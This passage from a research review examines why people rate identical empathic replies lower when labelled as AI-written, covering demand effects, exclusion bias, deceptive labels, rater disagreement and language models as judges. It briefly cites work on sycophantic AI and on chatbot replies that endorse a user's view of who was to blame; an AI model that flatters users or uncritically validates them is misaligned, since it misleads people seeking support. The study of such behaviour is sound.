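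The near-equal ratings for cognitive replies also count against this explanation. Working out what a stranger is going through takes effort too, so if readers were rewarding effort in general, the human label should have raised the ratings of those replies as well. Perhaps readers value effort only as evidence of something they can't see in the words, such as concern.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, proposes that a person's empathy leads the recipient to revise their expectations about closeness and future commitment. For example, a friend who listens to you tonight is more likely to help you move house next month. On this view, a low-effort or automated reply is a poor basis for such predictions. The psychologist Desmond Ong makes the same point to the Association for Psychological Science, saying that empathy builds a relationship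 one can turn to later.

This account explains why people might care about empathy beyond the comfort it brings, but it does not fit the experiments well. The supposed human in Study 1a was an anonymous participant, and nothing in the procedure suggested further contact, so recipients had no more reason to expect help from that person than from the AI. They may have responded out of habit, because in ordinary life someone who shows concern often stays around. If so, the label effect should grow when participants expect further contact with the same partner and shrink when they know there will be none. Varying that expectation would test the account directly. The existing label experiments support it no more than they support the explanation based on feelings.

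The three explanations could all be partly right, since someone who shares a feeling is more likely to make an effort and to help again. But they differ in what would remove the penalty. Evidence of a long and careful process might help an AI reply if readers value effort, but it would not help with readers who object that the author feels nothing.

### When a lower rating is reasonable

Reis and colleagues call their result a bias against AI, and Festor and colleagues write of a "negativity bias". The word "bias" fits if the label leads people to misjudge something it has no bearing on, but it fits less well if people are judging the author, since the labels name different authors.

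Suppose that a reader's rating is a weighted average of what the text shows, *T*, and what the reader expects from that kind of author, *E*:

rating = *wT* + (1 − *w*)*E*

When the same text appears under both labels, the text's contribution, *T*, cancels out. The label effect is then (1 − *w*) times the difference in expectations, where *w* is the weight the reader gives the text. Suppose the reader expects 2 points more from a person than from an AI. Readers can judge clarity almost entirely from the text, so *w* might be 0.95 and the label effect 0.1. They can judge concern only partly from the text, so *w* might be 0.7 and the effect 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the real pattern is similar, with little or no effect on comprehensibility or cognitive replies and a larger one on replies about feeling and caring. Rating this way is a sensible use of both the text and the label if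 the reader's expectations are sound.

Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* that nothing on the AI's side waits for the user, misses them or cares about them between messages. Each reply is a new computation on the text supplied to the model. If a companion app sends a good-morning greeting, a separate scheduling system has prompted the model to write it. What the app appears to have learned about a user is stored in files that somebody can edit or replace, while the model stays the same. On this view, a user who gives AI-written concern less credit than a friend's has understood the system correctly.

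In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, the philosophers Alexander Tagesson and Jakob Stenseke object to judging the worth of artificial empathy by recipients' attitudes. Some people distrust psychologists and avoid therapy that would help them, but their distrust does not make therapy worthless. Tagesson and Stenseke also think that attitudes could change if an algorithm cared for one particular person more than for anyone else, as friends do. Fabes and colleagues would presumably answer that such an algorithm has only had its files changed. The point about therapy would still hold, because a reader who is right that nobody is behind the words can still lose out by ignoring them.

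The medical experiments contain the clearest candidate for a real bias. People rated doctor-revised advice no more reliable than advice from the chatbot alone, even though a doctor's check bears directly on reliability. That is hard to defend as a reasonable judgement about the author, unless people doubted that the doctor had done more than glance at the advice.

### Whether the effect is shrinking

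Festor and colleagues suggest that their small label effects may reflect a real change as people get used to friendly AI text. Some newer studies outside emotional support seem to agree. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no penalty for disclosing AI help with computer code among professionals, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. It also cites an earlier study by Gai and colleagues in which reviewers as a whole imposed a penalty, but those who had adopted AI did not (*d* = −0.02). If familiarity removes the penalty, the penalty should fade as more people use AI.

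However, responses to code are a poor guide to responses to comfort, because reviewers can judge whether code works by reading it and don't need the author of a bug fix to care about them. The disclosure also named a person as the author and AI as a tool, so a human remained responsible for the result. Familiarity might remove doubts about competence but not doubts about whether the author cares.

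*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people and found that a plain notice that a system was an AI did not lower their sense that it understood, validated and cared for them. But the comparison was with the same system without a notice, and people who already assume they are talking to an AI learn nothing from being told so. The study does not show how they would have responded to a human label. *Know Your Author* did use a human label. Its average effect was near zero, but the AI label helped or hurt depending on the reader's attitude to AI, so individual reactions could still have been strong.

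In the direct test of emotional support, Zhao's replication found an effect that was, if anything, larger than the original, so it gives no sign that the effect has declined. But the model and the participants had also changed, so the replication can't rule out a decline.

Attitudes to people who get help from AI may be changing separately. Zhao wonders whether people now find such help more acceptable, as long as the reply still comes from a person. Most interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw it as a sign of effort when someone consulted AI about how to communicate with them. One nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had done this. A few found the practice insincere, though all of them had used AI this way themselves. The daughter could see her mother's effort in the context of their existing relationship, whereas a participant in Study 1a who suspected AI help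 had only the reply to judge by.

The gap, AH − AA, can shrink because ratings under the AI label rise or because ratings under the human label fall, so a smaller gap would not necessarily mean that people had come to value AI empathy more. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry warns that ratings under the human label could fall, because messages may no longer seem sincere once people assume that AI writes all of them. On the Indian helpline, the share of chats in which clients suspected AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025, although people answered every chat. To distinguish the two causes of a smaller gap, researchers would need to repeat the experiment over several years with the same replies and track the average rating under each label as well as the gap.

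## Demand characteristics, disbelief and excluded participants

Participants who give the answers they think the researchers want could enlarge the measured label effect, and participants who doubt the label will shrink it. Researchers can also create a label effect after collecting the ratings, by excluding more people under one label than under the other.

### When the label gives the study away

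Participants can know what a study is about without changing their answers. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), drawing on work by Corneille and Lush, distinguishes between being aware of the hypothesis, wanting to comply with it and having a strategy for doing so. A participant who sees the label on every page, as in the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, will probably realise that authorship matters. To help the researchers, the participant must also guess which result they expect. The researchers might hope to show that people undervalue AI, or that a chatbot comforts people as well as a friend does.

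Festor and colleagues expected the AI label to lower ratings of emotional empathy in Experiment 1, but found no significant effect. They then predicted no effect in Experiment 2, where the label did lower ratings. Participants trying to confirm the researchers' actual hypothesis would not have produced that result, though they may have guessed the hypothesis wrongly and acted on that guess.

The risk of demand effects is greater when one person sees both labels. That person can tell that the study compares them and can move the two ratings apart, whereas someone who sees only "written by AI" may not know that other participants see a different label. In experiments 2 and 3 of *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants in the labelled groups saw a labelled GPT-4 reply and a labelled human reply to each of ten accounts. Demand may therefore have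 contributed to the fall in GPT-4's lead, but readers may also weigh authorship more heavily when they see two authors side by side.

Political scientists disagree about how much showing people several conditions distorts results. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that it rarely does. An objection in *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* is that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

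A small chatbot study shows how hard it can be to distinguish demand effects from real responses. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as a human research assistant named Sam and the other as "Chatbot D12". Most participants suspected that both were chatbots, yet they wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, thinks the introduction alone prompted a more social response. Participants may also have behaved as the introduction suggested they should, although simple compliance does not explain why they rated D12 slightly friendlier.

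### Telling participants the expected result

Researchers can measure demand by creating it on purpose. They tell a random group of participants what result they expect, tell the rest nothing, and see whether the effect under study changes. In a label experiment, the quantity of interest would be:

D = (human label − AI label, among those told) − (human label − AI label, among those not told)

If D is close to zero, knowing the hypothesis does not change the label effect.

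*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) applied this method to five political science experiments with more than 12,000 online participants. One experiment tested whether people prefer news from outlets that favour their party. Without any hint, 33% of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis raised the share of correct guesses by 14 to 19 percentage points but did not move the experiments' results towards it. Even a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis made no detectable difference on average, though it did in some experiments.

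Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) also found no effect on answers among 2,254 people recruited through Prolific, a site that many of the empathy studies use. In one of the three experiments in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, participants judged a written moral dilemma, a task fairly close to judging a supportive reply.

Inattention may explain some of these null results. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants could not identify the hypothesis even after reading it. A post on a statistics blog, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), discusses the argument that demand effects seem to be missing only for this reason. Inattention would limit demand effects in an empathy study, but inattentive participants might also miss the author label.

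Other researchers have found that hints change answers, usually by a little. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) ran 11 tasks, mostly economic games, with about 19,000 online participants. Some participants were told that the researchers expected people to give, work or invest more than normal, and others were told that they expected less. The two groups' answers differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the researchers instead said that participants would "do us a favor" by choosing more or less, the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations. If ordinary experiments create less demand than these messages do, people's undistorted answers lie between the two groups' answers.

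If demand pushed ratings up under the human label and down under the AI label, each as strongly as the milder hints did, the label effect would be overestimated by roughly 0.13 standard deviations. That is about half of the 0.27 that Reis and colleagues found for the empathy of medical advice, and over a third of the 0.34 in the first study by Rubin and colleagues. Pressure as strong as asking for a favour could account for both effects entirely, but a label is much less explicit than such a request. Ratings may also be easier to shift than choices in economic games, because changing a rating costs participants no money.

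*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* reports a somewhat larger average effect across 52 studies, with explicit cues moving answers towards the hypothesis by *g* = 0.21. The effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89, so answers sometimes move away from the hypothesis.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether an "ill-intentioned" researcher could manufacture a result by pushing participants in two conditions in opposite directions. Strong pressure did not remove or reverse real differences between the conditions, but in online samples large enough to detect very small effects, it could create an apparent difference where none existed. Most of the evidence for the label effect also comes from large online samples.

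de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from recent evidence that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough. Demand is therefore unlikely to explain the whole label effect in experiments that show each person one label. It could still explain a good part of the smallest effects.

No empathy study appears to have measured demand this way. Adding the test would take only an extra sentence in the instructions for some participants. A weaker safeguard is to ask everyone afterwards what they thought the study was about, as *Can Humans Detect AI?* does.

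Demand could change what participants feel as well as what they report. *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* examines people's ability to produce experiences that fit what a situation seems to call for. This ability explained much of some effects that depend on belief, such as ASMR (the tingling some people get from soft sounds), but not classic visual illusions. Feeling heard probably depends on belief too. A participant who senses that a reply from a person is supposed to be comforting might really be comforted, and asking for honest answers would not remove that effect.

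### Doubting the label and guessing the author

Disbelief makes the label effect look smaller. Suppose that believing a person wrote a reply raises its rating by 0.5 points. If 20% of participants under the human label think an AI wrote it, and 10% under the AI label think a person did, the measured effect is (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.35 points. This assumes that participants who disbelieve their label give the same ratings as those who believe the other label. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, some participants who were told that a human wrote the reply suspected AI help, so the effect of belief may be larger than the published effect.

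Blinded raters can guess the source too, though few empathy studies ask them to. Muthukumar also asked the 30 raters which of two replies to each of the nine scenarios came from an AI. On average, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, but accuracy ranged from 30% to 80% across scenarios. In the hardest scenario, about explaining a difficult idea, the human writer began, "I think that you are struggling with this concept", and offered to recommend some papers, while Claude asked which parts were unclear. Most participants mistook the human reply for the AI's, perhaps because they expected a machine to sound cold.

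The chatbots' lead in compassion tended to be larger in scenarios where more people identified the AI. The correlation, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.53, but with only nine scenarios it could easily be due to chance. It also compares scenarios rather than raters, so it does not show whether raters who suspected a reply came from an AI scored it lower. If the guessing question came after each scenario, as the paper seems to describe, all the raters knew from the second scenario onwards that some replies came from an AI.

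Linking each person's guess to their rating would be more informative, but the rating could have influenced the guess, as with suspected AI help. Asking for the guess first would avoid this, but it would also make every reader think about AI before judging the reply.

### Why "no label" is not a neutral baseline

A reader who sees no label still has some idea of who wrote the text. Let *p* be the average probability that readers give to AI authorship when the text is in fact by an AI, and *q* the same probability when it is by a person. If the label effect L is the same for both kinds of text and readers apply it in proportion to their suspicion, then:

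AI's lead without labels = S − (*p* − *q*)L

In the invented table at the start, the source effect is 0.7 and the label effect is 0.5. If readers cannot tell the texts apart, *p* equals *q* and the AI leads by 0.7. If they always guess correctly, *p* is 1, *q* is 0, and the lead is 0.2, the same as under truthful labels. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, the lead is 0.5. Blinded studies of identical replies could therefore report different leads just because their readers differ in how well they recognise AI text.

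This also affects comparisons between blinded and truthfully labelled ratings. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, telling readers who wrote each response more than halved GPT-4's lead. If some blinded readers had already recognised GPT-4's style, that drop understates how much authorship mattered to readers.

In Experiment 1 by Festor and colleagues, unlabelled ratings were close to those under the human label. Splitting the averages by source gives rough values for *p* and *q*. GPT-4's texts scored 0.05 points lower without a label than with the human label, and 0.18 lower with the AI label. Readers who saw no label thus rated these texts as if they gave AI authorship a probability of about 0.3. For the human texts, the drops were 0.01 and 0.10, which gives a probability of about 0.1. Chance could easily produce such small differences, but one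 would expect this pattern if a few readers recognised the AI's texts.

### Excluding people who fail the check

Researchers often drop participants who can't say who supposedly wrote the reply. This can bias the comparison between labels, even though a label that someone missed cannot have affected them. Random assignment makes the groups comparable only as long as everyone stays in. If the label influences who passes the check, the people who remain under one label may differ from those who remain under the other.

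In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 2,000 readers of a medical forum and show them a reply, labeled as a physician's for half of them and as a chatbot's for the other half. The label doesn't affect anyone's rating. Careful readers rate the reply 3.5, and skimmers rate it 4.5. Skimmers miss the label and assume a physician answered, so they pass the check under the physician label and fail it under the chatbot label.

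| | Physician label | Chatbot label |
|---|---|---|
| Careful readers (rating 3.5) | 600 | 600 |
| Skimmers (rating 4.5) | 400 | 400 |
| Average for everyone assigned | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| People who pass the check | 1,000 | 600 |
| Average after exclusions | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The exclusions created a label effect of 0.4 points. If skimmers gave low ratings instead, the same rule would create an effect in the opposite direction or hide a real one.

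Excluding participants for disbelieving the label could bias the results more than excluding them for forgetting it. Participants who were told the reply came from a human but answer "AI" may be those who found it cold, so excluding them raises the average rating under the human label. Those who were told it came from an AI but answer "human" may have found it especially warm, so excluding them lowers the average under the AI label and widens the gap further.

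The medical experiment in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* may have had this problem. The team recruited 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed an attention question, named the stated author and summarised the patient's question accurately. Of these, 476 saw the chatbot label and 978 saw the physician label. The paper reports random assignment, but not the allocation ratio or the number of exclusions under each label.

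Either exclusions or planned assignment could explain the imbalance between the groups. If the team assigned about 1,242 people to each label, it kept 38% under the chatbot label and 79% under the physician label. The instructions described a forum called AskDocs, so people who missed the label could well have assumed that a doctor replied. If the team deliberately assigned twice as many people to the physician label, it kept 57% under the chatbot label and 59% under the physician label, so exclusions did not cause the imbalance. The final ratio of almost exactly one to two makes a planned difference plausible, but the published numbers don't show which explanation is correct.

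The answer matters for the label's 0.30-point effect on empathy ratings. If equal numbers of people were assigned to each label, the physician group would contain about 500 more people than the chatbot group, and these extra people would make up roughly half of the physician group. If they rated replies 0.6 points higher than the others did, they would account for the entire effect. The preference for ChatGPT's text is much less vulnerable to this problem, because under each label nearly equal numbers of people read ChatGPT's and physicians' replies.

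Exclusions almost certainly caused the unequal group sizes in Festor and colleagues' Experiment 1. They had planned for 300 people per group. Of 931 participants, they excluded 288 who misremembered their instructions, and ended up with 268 in the AI-label group, 218 in the human-label group and 155 in the unlabelled group. With roughly equal assignment, they lost about 14% of the AI-label group, 30% of the human-label group and half of the unlabelled group.

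The recall question helps to explain this. To pass, people in the unlabelled group had to choose "Rate empathic advice without knowing the author". Anyone who had assumed a human author could reasonably pick the option about human-written advice and be excluded. Those who remained had noticed that the instructions named no author, which makes this group an even less natural baseline.

Such losses could matter because the label effects in this experiment were only 0.12 to 0.17 points. The AI group kept about 50 more people than the human group, which is 19% of the AI group's final size. If those people rated everything half a point lower than the rest of the AI group, they would lower its average by about 0.09 points. If they rated everything higher, they would hide part of a real effect.

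Experiment 2 is more trustworthy on this point because, with more prominent labels, only 103 of 616 people failed the check and the final groups were almost equal, at 255 and 245. In the first experiment by Reis and colleagues, the test statistics imply exactly 350 people per label, so a label effect can appear without an imbalance like the one in the medical experiment. Even with equal groups, exclusions could have biased the results if different kinds of people left each group.

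The remedy is to analyse all participants under the label they were assigned, whether or not they noticed it. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It keeps the groups comparable but lowers the estimated effect. If the assigned groups differ by 0.20 points and 80% of participants noticed their label, the effect among those who noticed is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 points, assuming the label had no effect on the others. Researchers can still safely exclude inattentive people if they test attention before showing the label, because the label can't affect who fails.

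Neither paper reports an analysis of all participants in the conditions to which they were assigned. Festor and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers may be able to run one. Until someone does, their Experiment 1 is weak evidence about small label effects in either direction.

### Lying about the author

Crossed experiments depend on deception because half of their combinations carry a false label. Experiments that label AI replies as human deceive everyone in that group. Ruben and colleagues call it "an ethical imperative" to tell patients when a chatbot helped to write a message, but their method required them to mislead participants about who had written a message. The two are compatible if participants agree to take part in research, face little risk and learn the truth afterwards, as Festor and colleagues' participants did.

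Mummolo and Peterson suggest that researchers may often not need to deceive participants about a study's purpose, because knowing the purpose rarely changes the results. Their argument does not extend to false author labels, because the label's effect is what the experiment tests.

The deception is more serious for recipients than for observers. A person who rates advice to an imaginary friend loses little by learning that GPT-4 wrote it, but someone who has described losing a job and felt that another person cared may feel foolish or hurt. In a report on the Sam experiment, Dolan warns that even subtle deception can damage trust and may be inappropriate with vulnerable people. Deception may also make later experiments less reliable, since online participants who have learned that one label was false have reason to doubt the next.

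Researchers can use truthful labels to directly measure the difference, S − L, in how people rate AI and human replies in ordinary use. They need false labels only to find out how much of that difference comes from the wording and how much from beliefs about the author.

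## How results depend on who does the rating

The averages in the earlier experiments depend on who gave the ratings. Clinicians, patients and people taking part in a conversation can rate similar replies, and sometimes identical ones, differently.

### Clinicians and patients

Among the 15 medical studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the results on lupus depended most clearly on the rater. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT4's proficiency in addressing patients' questions on systemic lupus erythematosus*, collected 95 common questions, 55 in Chinese and 40 in English. Rheumatologists and patients then scored answers from GPT-4 and from specialists on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4's lead in empathy, in points, was:

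| Questions | Rated by rheumatologists | Rated by patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.48 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.18 (*p* = 0.249) |
| English | 0.13 (*p* = 0.80) | 1.32 (*p* < 0.001) |

Rheumatologists gave GPT-4 a clear lead in empathy only on the Chinese questions, while patients did so only on the English ones. Physician's Weekly reported that rheumatologists rated GPT-4 higher for empathy and patients saw little difference, which matches the Chinese results but not the English ones. Language may not be the cause, because the two sets contained different questions and different patients probably rated them.

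In two other studies in the review, the difference in *p*-values overstates the disagreement between rater groups. On thyroid conditions, patients and surgeons both rated ChatGPT's answers as more compassionate than the specialists', with *p* < 0.001 for patients and *p* = 0.007 for surgeons. But there were 26 patients and only 11 surgeons, and a larger panel can produce a smaller *p*-value from the same gap. In *Comparing the quality of ChatGPT- and physician-generated responses to patients' dermatology questions* (2024), dermatologists replied to their own patients, and their lead over ChatGPT was significant among seven physician raters (*p* = 0.001) but not among the three other raters (*p* = 0.09). Three raters are too few to show that lay people see these replies differently.

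The sharpest disagreement comes from cancer care. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, gathered 4,257 written consultations from 17 Chinese oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same patients' messages. A panel of three other oncologists and a panel of 20 people in treatment for cancer scored the replies for empathy, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The published counts give these averages:

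| Type of consultation | Panel | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient education | Oncologists | 2.48 | 4.01 |
| Patient education | Patients | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Treatment decisions | Oncologists | 3.13 | 3.43 |
| Treatment decisions | Patients | 3.94 | 2.56 |

In consultations about explaining a symptom or a test result, patients gave both GPT-4 and the physicians a median of 4, while the oncologists rated GPT-4 about 1.5 points higher. In consultations about choosing a treatment, patients rated the physicians about 1.4 points higher, with medians of 4 for the physicians and 2 for GPT-4, but the oncologists still rated GPT-4 slightly higher.

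Patients' empathy scores may have reflected more than tone. On treatment decisions, patients found 93% of the physicians' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of GPT-4's, and someone who distrusts a treatment recommendation may not see much concern in it. Patients also found GPT-4's replies less complete, although the oncologists saw no significant difference in completeness. The set-up could also have lowered GPT-4's scores, because it received only the patient's side of each exchange and could not see what the doctor had already asked or explained. That does not explain why the oncologists preferred GPT-4's replies.

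Thousands of consultations make even a small gap statistically significant, but they don't make up for having so few raters. Another three oncologists might have disagreed with these three, and only two patients scored each consultation. The patients were also observers, because they read other people's messages.

Patients do not always rate physicians' answers higher, either. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Richter and colleagues report that 64 patients rated GPT-4's answers 4.18 for empathy on average and the physicians' answers 2.70.

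### Differences between raters and between texts

Individual raters within a panel often disagree as much as the panels do. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, had patients and rheumatologists rate AI answers to 80 questions without knowing which system wrote them. The answers came from three chatbots and from Google's AI summaries. The team measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the answers, with the rest due to the raters and to error. For a single rheumatologist it was 0.11, and for a single patient between 0.07 and 0.20, depending on the disease. (The ratings covered other qualities as well as empathy.)

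Averaging over several raters helps. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For five rheumatologists this gives 0.38, which matches the published figure. Reaching 0.8 would take 33 of them.

Reliability was low partly because the answers were similar and most got good marks, which left raters few real differences to detect. Both panels still ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first most often (patients for 59% of answers, rheumatologists for 63%) and Google's summaries last. Two panels can therefore agree on the best system over many questions even when individual raters disagree about a particular answer.

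Festor and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in their ratings of break-up advice came from differences between raters and how much came from differences between texts. For overall quality in Experiment 1, raters accounted for about 29% and texts for about 19%. The remaining 52% came from individual raters' reactions to particular texts and from random error. The shares were similar for the three empathy ratings, at 27% to 32% for raters and 19% to 22% for texts.

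The raters' share arises because some people give everything higher marks than others do. This difference mostly cancels out of the source effect if each person rates texts from both sources. But even then, if some people like chatbot prose and others find it cloying, the AI's lead will depend on who is on the panel. Festor and colleagues' statistical model allowed raters to differ in overall generosity but not in their preference between sources, so the 29% does not measure how much those preferences vary.

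The texts' share determines how many texts an experiment needs. Some replies are better than others whoever writes them, so a small set of AI replies may happen to be unusually good. Let *v* be the share of the variation due to texts and *n* the number of texts from each source. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the gap between sources, is then at least:

√(2*v*/*n*) standard deviations

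With *v* = 0.20, the standard error is 0.28 for five texts per source and 0.09 for 50. With five texts per source, a gap of half a standard deviation would be less than two standard errors from zero even with unlimited raters, because extra raters only make the estimates for the same ten texts more precise.

Suppose a team can collect 750 ratings per source, with each person rating both sources equally often. It could get 15 ratings for each of 50 texts, or 150 for each of five. Including the remaining 52% of the variation, the standard error is about 0.10 with 50 texts and 0.29 with five. If the team treated every rating as independent, it would calculate a standard error of about 0.05 in both cases and be far too confident, especially with five texts.

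The problem is worst when a single reply represents a whole system. In their unlabelled study, Osborne and Bailey compared one ChatGPT reply with 95 human ones. If replies there varied as much as in this calculation, the standard error of the difference between ChatGPT's replies in general and human replies would be √(0.20/1 + 0.20/95), or about 0.45 standard deviations, however many people took part. The true figure may be lower, because a chatbot's replies to one request probably vary less than the replies of 95 people. Having both sources answer the same problems also helps, because it removes variation due to the problems.

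### Attitudes to AI

Festor and colleagues tested whether personal characteristics explained some of the differences between raters. In both experiments, people with more positive attitudes to AI gave higher ratings for overall quality and for all three components of empathy. People who liked using technology also gave higher ratings on all four measures in the first experiment, but only for overall quality in the second. Age and self-reported empathy made no significant difference.

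The association between positive attitudes to AI and higher ratings covers all the texts that people read, including human advice with a human label, so it does not show that AI enthusiasts favour AI text. People who readily agree with questionnaire statements would produce the same pattern, because they would agree both that AI is promising and that an author seems caring. Attitudes would change the AI's lead only if they raised ratings of AI text more than ratings of human text, and the paper does not report a test of this. The Bing Chat experiment found something closer to this effect, since the AI label lowered ratings less among people who thought well of the chatbot.

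Festor and colleagues asked about attitudes toward AI after the ratings, so, as in that experiment, the ratings may have influenced the attitudes. Accounting for attitudes barely changed the source and label results. A sample of AI enthusiasts might therefore give higher marks overall without giving AI a larger lead.

### People inside the conversation

All the raters described so far in this section judged replies to somebody else. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in which the raters took part in the conversation themselves. Online workers read a news article and discussed it by text with another worker or with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers told the chatbot to act like a highly empathetic person and to write no more than two sentences at a time. They analysed 96 conversations with chatbots and 59 between people.

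Users rated whether their partner "had genuine empathy" on a scale from 1 to 7, giving human partners an average of 5.42 and chatbots 4.04. On separate scales from 0 to 4, the gap was smallest for cognitive empathy (2.66 for human partners against 2.33 for chatbots) and largest for affective empathy (2.37 against 1.62). Users felt equally close to both kinds of partner.

These results are the opposite of those in the blinded medical studies, where chatbots led by 0.87 standard deviations on average, but taking part in the conversation is only one possible reason for the difference. The chatbot's messages began with "Bot:", so users could see that they were talking to a machine. The word "genuine" in the question about empathy gave them a reason to mark down any machine, however it wrote. The two-sentence limit also ruled out the long replies, full of paraphrase and validation, that observers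 tend to rate highly. And the users were discussing the news rather than receiving support for a problem of their own.

Liu and colleagues also report that conversations with chatbots scored higher for overall quality after adjustment for perceived empathy. Chatbots scored lower on empathy, and users who found their partner more empathic also rated the conversation higher, so the chatbots' lead in quality must be smaller without the adjustment. The paper gives no unadjusted averages.

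Machines are not generally at a disadvantage in live conversation. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled studies that compared human partners with chatbots, robots and virtual characters that performed equally well. In the category covering relational qualities such as rapport, responsiveness and empathy, machines scored 0.71 standard deviations lower than humans in five studies where people only imagined an interaction described in writing. In 12 studies with real-time interaction, machines scored 0.08 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.23.

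People who read a description of a partner rely mostly on their expectations of machines, while people in a real exchange can judge what the partner does. That could explain the contrast, but the two groups of studies also differed in other ways. Three studies in this category measured how well a partner attended to customers' needs and found an especially large gap of 0.87. In eight of the real-time studies, a person secretly operated the machine, so participants attributed human behaviour to a machine. Only five studies measured perceived empathy itself. In those, machines scored 0.22 lower on average, but the interval, from −0.65 to 0.21, is too wide to show whether people perceive machines as less empathetic.

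### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to score replies. Liu and colleagues ran several automated scorers on conversations their users had rated.

| Scorer | Human partners | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Users (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| GPT-4o, without being told which partners were chatbots | 4.98 | 4.10 |
| Model trained on ratings of conversations between people | 5.99 | 6.00 |
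| Model that scores expressed understanding (0 to 2) | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Model that scores emotional reactions (0 to 2) | 0.32 | 0.52 |

People were rated as more empathic than chatbots, less empathic or about the same, depending on who did the rating. GPT-4o's average ratings came closest to the users' averages, but its ratings of individual conversations had a correlation of only 0.07 with the users' own. It therefore reproduced the average gap between people and chatbots but gave almost no information about which users had found their partner empathic. It may have reproduced the gap partly by recognising chatbots, since it could tell them from people 61% of the time.

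Later studies compared language models with trained raters and got better results. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three experts, online workers and three language models rated the conversations on 21 items from four questionnaires. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts. Two clinically trained raters, 94 lay people and two other language models scored how far each reply soothed the poster, reframed the situation, or endorsed the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame.

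Both teams measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Who is compared | Kumar and colleagues, median item | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Experts with language model | 0.60 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
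| Experts with lay raters | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The last three columns are from Chi and colleagues. (The 0.33 is calculated from the table of items in Kumar and colleagues' paper, whose discussion gives 0.20.) The models agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other, and better than lay raters did. Both teams compared the models with the experts' combined scores, which contain less random error than one expert's scores. This may be why the models seem to do better than the experts on endorsement.

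The models agreed most with the experts on behaviour that is easy to see in the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.86 on whether a supporter encouraged the other person to say more. It was only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. A safety check would particularly need to catch dismissive replies, so a model can average 0.60 across items and still have a serious weakness.

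Lay raters also had trouble recognizing dismissiveness. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four online workers agreed, while the others variously thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding.

Chi and colleagues found a similar problem with endorsement. When both experts agreed that a reply contained a particular form of endorsement, most lay raters noticed it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from 42% to 75%. The 30 cases were probably the more obvious ones, since both experts had spotted them. Lay raters also found replies written in the style of a friend and of a therapist about equally helpful, although the friend style endorsed the user's view more often and reframed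 it less.

Neither study shows that a language model can fairly compare human replies with AI replies. People wrote all the supportive messages in Kumar and colleagues' conversations, and GPT-5.6 wrote all the replies in Chi and colleagues' study. A model that agrees with experts within each kind of text could still favour one kind over the other. Chi and colleagues also picked test replies with a wide range of endorsement, and agreement would probably be lower on a more typical set, where most replies contain little endorsement.

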